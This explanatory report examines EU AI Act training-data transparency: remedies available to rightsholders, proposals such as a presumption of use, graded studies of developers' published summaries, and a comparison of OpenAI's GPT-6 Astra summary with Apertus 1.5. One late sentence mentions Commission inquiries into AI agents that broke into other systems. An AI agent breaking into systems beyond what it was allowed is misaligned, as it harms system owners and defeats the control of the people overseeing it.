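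The Commission recommends that developers voluntarily answer rightsholders' questions about domains that are not on the list. This could help a small publisher with its own website. It is less useful to the novelist, whose book may have come from a dataset, or to the photographer, who would have to ask about every site that might have used a picture. A developer that expects a lawsuit also has little reason to volunteer evidence, and a rightsholder cannot easily verify a denial.

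The Commission points out that its recommendation leaves other remedies intact, such as Article 8 of Directive 2004/48 on the enforcement of intellectual property rights. Under that article, a court hearing an infringement case can order an infringer, and some third parties, to disclose the origin and distribution networks of infringing goods or services, if the request is justified and proportionate. The article suits cases about counterfeit goods better than cases about AI models, and it is not obvious that a list of training data counts as information about "origin".

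Article 6 of the same directive looks more useful. It lets a court order the opposing party to produce evidence it controls, subject to the protection of confidential information. But the claimant must first present reasonably available evidence to support the claim. The newspaper could use the domain list for this. The novelist knows only that the developer used some fiction, which may not be enough to obtain an order.

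Parliament's resolution proposes a third option, in which developers would give the details to a trusted intermediary, such as the EU's Intellectual Property Office. The intermediary would notify rightsholders whose content the developer had used and check whether developers were meeting their transparency obligations. Competitors would not see the full list. This proposal probably does the most to reconcile the two sides' interests, since a novelist needs to know only about their own book.

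The intermediary would still have to match files to owners. The Commission is finalising a study of a registry in which rightsholders could record opt-outs, using digital fingerprints that identify content wherever it appears. Fingerprinting could in principle also find the photographer's pictures on other people's sites, though the Commission has not proposed the registry as a way to search training data. Some rightsholders are wary of registries. Keller reports that CISAC, the confederation of authors' societies, said a central one would add "administrative and bureaucratic hurdles".

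The most forceful proposal is a presumption of use. If a developer did not fully meet its transparency obligations, courts would presume that it had used the claimant's work unless it proved otherwise. Parliament asked the Commission to propose this, and wants developers that lose such cases to pay the rightsholder's reasonable legal costs. IMPF (2026), which represents independent music publishers, would also apply the presumption to developers that refuse to discuss licensing.

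A presumption of use puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has the records, without requiring it to publish them. But to rebut the presumption, the developer might have to show a court much of its training data, and proving that a work is absent from trillions of tokens can be difficult when copies and extracts circulate widely. The effect would also depend on which obligations a developer must breach to trigger the presumption. If the only obligation were to complete the current template, a developer that did so correctly would face no presumption, and the novelist would be no better off. Parliament ties the presumption to the much broader transparency its resolution calls for. Even then, the presumption would settle only whether the developer used the work, and the parties could still dispute whether the text and data mining exception applies.

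### The Commission's copyright review

In May 2026 the Commission asked for evidence on whether rightsholders have adequate access to information about training data, ahead of a possible legislative proposal in early 2027 (MLex, *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU*, 2026). Of the 432 responses that Keller analysed, 185 asked for work-level disclosure, while 13 backed the technology industry's preference for aggregate summaries and respect for trade secrets. These counts partly reflect who took part, since rightsholders submitted 241 responses and the AI and technology industry only 33. But rightsholders are nearly unanimous about disclosure, even though they disagree about the opt-out, and Keller considers transparency the area where the Commission would meet the least resistance.

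A more targeted consultation followed on 29 September. The European Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d'information sur les défis* lists four subjects: the use of protected content in AI, online piracy of live events and similar content, payments to performers and music producers, and copyright in scientific research. The Commission's questionnaire, *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, has a separate section on licensing and enforcement for generative AI. The consultation closed on 3 November, the day Szpunar delivered his opinion.

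## What developers have published and how the Commission has responded

In January 2026, nearly six months after the duty took effect, Blankvoort and colleagues searched the web and developers' model pages, legal pages and technical reports for summaries. They found summaries from four smaller developers but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Microsoft had posted a document about its Phi-4 model that resembled the template, but did not present it as the summary the Act requires.

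### Grading the first five documents

The researchers divided the template into 242 questions, with separate questions for whether the developer gives its name and whether it gives its contact details. They scored each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 and gave more weight to the questions they considered important. Each question measures one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score. Accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score, which covers whether people can find, understand and act on the information.

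| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Microsoft left out whole parts of the form, including most of the section on user data. It answered one question in the section on scraped data by stating that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. However, Microsoft first released Phi-4 in December 2024, so it does not have to publish a summary for that model until August 2027.

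The scores favour developers with little to report. The researchers left out questions that did not apply, so a developer that says it used no private datasets can get full marks for transparency in that section. Apertus and SmolLM3 scored 100% for transparency on private, scraped and user data, although most of the detailed questions in those sections did not apply to them. Bria AI trained its model only on licensed data, about which the template asks very little. SpeakLeash had more to report about scraping, and it scored 51% for usefulness in that section. The high scores therefore do not show how well a developer with a huge web crawl and many private datasets could do.

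The study has other limits. One researcher scored each document and a second checked the result, so there were no independent scores to compare. The team had not yet tested its questions with rightsholders or the AI Office, and it could not check developers' answers against the actual training data. Mozilla, which funded the study and employs one of its three authors, had earlier helped propose a more demanding template.

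### The rush to publish before enforcement

In mid-2026, Maynard's *EU AI Act training transparency* still listed Anthropic, Mistral and xAI as having published no training-data summary. The three companies described their training data in a paragraph of a model card, the document that developers release to describe a model. Maynard attributed the missing summaries to the law's later deadline for older models rather than to defiance.

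The prospect of fines, rather than the timetable, seems to explain when OpenAI published its summaries. OpenAI put GPT-5.2 on the EU market on 11 December 2025, but its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months late and three days before enforcement began. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) came out a day earlier, about three months after that model's release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a month after enforcement began and had the summary ready the day before the launch.

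By 7 August, Blankvoort and Pandit's group at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 summaries and evaluated 38 of them. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives an average grade of about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The main findings were:

- No developer had named the websites it crawled.
- Most named Common Crawl without saying which version they used. The archive comes out in dated editions, so a rightsholder cannot tell which edition to search.
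- Mistral had not named its crawler, which a website owner needs to know in order to block it.
- Google had published one document for a whole family of models, even where it had trained them differently. Anthropic and Mistral had published separate summaries for related models.
- Some of the language was too vague to hold a developer to. Microsoft, for instance, wrote that it "may use" a measure to filter out illegal content.
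- The summaries were very hard to find. OpenAI had put its own on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one, including 14 from Google. Among the 64 summaries it had graded, all six from OpenAI, all eight from Anthropic and all three from Meta got a D+ for usefulness. Google's two and Mistral's five got a C.

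The count of missing summaries is preliminary and may be too high, because one summary can cover several releases. For example, the group could not find a summary for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol may not need its own if OpenAI built it on GPT-5.6 Luna, which has one. OpenAI says each of its summaries is meant to cover "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", which fits this reading.

### What OpenAI names and what it only describes

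OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), from an open project, is a useful comparison. It covers Apertus 1.5, the successor to the model that scored highest in January.

| Field | GPT-6 Astra | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens, specified as 17 trillion |
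| Public datasets | Common Crawl for text; the rest by type | 18 named, with a full list online |
| Licensed data | "Other", with a note on partnerships | None |
| Other private datasets | Yes, in all four modalities; no names | None |
| Crawlers | GPTBot | "Yes", but no name |
| Period of crawling | March 2013 to May 2026 | Blank |
| Domain list | Kinds of website, but no domains | Blank |
| User data | From products such as ChatGPT and Codex | None |
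| Synthetic data | From GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed models | "Yes", but no model named |
| Code of Practice | Signed | Not signed |

The template requires developers to list the top 10% of scraped domains, but OpenAI lists types of website, such as research repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". It doesn't name any domains, explain the omission or offer the list on request. Its summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 contain the same sentence. On its face, this answer does not meet the requirement, which has no exception for large developers.

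**Public datasets.** OpenAI ticks text, images, audio and video, but names only Common Crawl, and only for text. Given the 3% threshold, it could leave out all its image, audio and video datasets only if it had used at least 34 of each. It may have used that many, but it does not say so.

OpenAI names GPTBot as its only crawler and gives the collection period as about March 2013 to May 2026. But OpenAI was founded in December 2015 and introduced GPTBot in 2023, so someone else must have collected the oldest pages, using a crawler that OpenAI does not name. If those pages came from an archive such as Common Crawl, they should be listed under public datasets instead.

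Such a long period also does little to help a newspaper find out whether OpenAI respected its opt-out. OpenAI says its crawler is designed to obey robots.txt and that it also looks for opt-outs in public web datasets. It does not say whether it removed pages it had copied before a site opted out. The Swiss developers say that if a site had blocked at least one of the common AI crawlers by January 2025, they removed its pages from every crawl back to 2013.

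**Licensed and private data.** OpenAI added a third box, "Other", to the yes-or-no question about commercial licences, and explained that it enters into "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives. It also says it obtained other private datasets, which it describes only as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts". The template lets OpenAI withhold the names of these datasets, but OpenAI also omits their languages and whether they contain copyrighted works, which the template requires it to disclose.

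On synthetic data, OpenAI names three of its own models and says it also used "specialized internal and third-party models". It describes the additional models' purpose but not the data they were trained on. The Commission's template asks about that data to prevent circumvention.

OpenAI's descriptions of its text mention reference works, technical documentation, source code and general web content, but not fiction or news, so a novelist cannot tell from them whether the training data included novels. A competitor also learns little. It could see from the three summaries that OpenAI's video data grew from under 1 million hours for GPT-5.2 to over 1 million for GPT-5.5, and could identify the OpenAI models that generated some of the synthetic data. OpenAI already publishes information about GPTBot on its website.

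OpenAI has a form for complaints about its compliance with the copyright chapter of the Code of Practice, according to its *EU AI Act* help page. The Commission recommends that developers offer to tell rightsholders whether a particular domain was scraped, but the page includes no such offer.

The Swiss summary also has gaps. It answers "yes" to the question about crawlers but leaves the rest of that section empty. The "yes" may be a mistake, since the summary describes the training data as coming from public datasets that other people compiled. It also names no model as the source of the synthetic data. The Trinity group still gave the summary an A+ for usefulness. A rightsholder can do much more with it than with OpenAI's, because anyone can download and search the 18 datasets.

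### Whether trade secrets explain the gaps

OpenAI does not mention trade secrets or confidentiality in the three summaries. It entered "N/A" in the comments field under the domain list, where it could have claimed that the list is secret. It may have given its reasons to the AI Office privately, but in public it has said even less than xAI did in California, where the judge found xAI's claims too general.

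The missing domains would be useful to both competitors and people with copyright claims, so their absence does not show which group OpenAI is more worried about. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* warns that the EU may inadvertently expose developers to legal claims by making them publish their sources.

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argues that if the small developers could complete the form, labs with far more money can too. This is a good answer to complaints about paperwork, but not to the trade secret objection. The Swiss developers had already decided to publish their data and the code that prepares it, so naming 18 datasets in a summary revealed nothing that a competitor could not already find. OpenAI, by contrast, competes partly on data that other companies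 do not have.

Companies that sell AI are a better comparison, and some have scored well. The Trinity group gave the German company Aleph Alpha an A+ for transparency and a C+ for usefulness, and the Italian company Domyn a B+ for both. Nvidia got a B and a C+ for its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models. But Nvidia makes most of its money from chips and has released some of its training data (Apertus 1.5 uses two of its datasets), so it probably has less to lose from disclosure than OpenAI. These grades show that a company can be much more open than the leading labs and stay in business, but they don't show how much the same openness would hurt OpenAI.

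The domain list is the most disputed disclosure, and no developer had published one by August. OpenAI did not publish one in September either. So there is still no direct evidence that such a list would help competitors, as xAI predicts, or that the large developers' lists would be nearly identical, as Open Future claims.

### The Commission's requests for information

In late 2025, Open Future complained that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published only brief descriptions of their training data, although all three had acknowledged the duty by signing the Code of Practice. Blankvoort and colleagues report that when the news site Euractiv asked in January 2026, Google and OpenAI replied that they were still working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not respond. The Commission was questioning whether leading developers complied, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short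 of EU transparency rules on training data*.

Before August 2026, the Commission could make requests of developers but could not enforce the Act. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, describes the Commission's supervision in that period as very cooperative. Observers did not expect the Commission to start with the training-data summary once it could enforce the Act. Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, reported that the AI Office would probably begin with safety and security.

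The Commission raised copyright in its first round of formal requests, sent on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information". It asked more than 30 companies to explain in detail how they comply with EU copyright rules. In an interview for Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. She did not name the developers.

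The Commission therefore began with the developers that had stayed silent, rather than those that had published a vague summary. A company that had filled in the form with generalities and answered informal questions might not have received a copyright request. Euractiv had already reported on the vague summaries on 7 August, under the headline "AI labs at odds with EU over half-hearted data disclosures", and its article on the requests repeated that many developers had provided only sketchy information or none.

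Companies must answer a formal request from the Commission. If a company does not, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or ask a developer to take specific measures. The AI Office has also opened a complaints tool, which rightsholders can use to report a summary with no domain list.

The same round included questions about cybersecurity and model safety, after several incidents at AI labs. Press coverage has tended to merge these subjects with the training-data summary. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) linked the incidents to the requests sent to dozens of companies, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) is about the incidents. The Commission's inquiries into AI agents that broke into other systems concern different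 duties, and their outcome will not determine what belongs in a summary.

By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a fine or any other decision about a summary, nor had it revised the template. The Trinity group describes the AI Office as still investigating compliance. A missing domain list should be one of the easier breaches to establish, because the form alone shows that a developer reports crawling the web but names no domains. If the AI Office demanded the list from OpenAI, the company would have to publish it or explain why it should not. To claim trade secrecy, OpenAI would need to give more detail than any developer has yet given in public.
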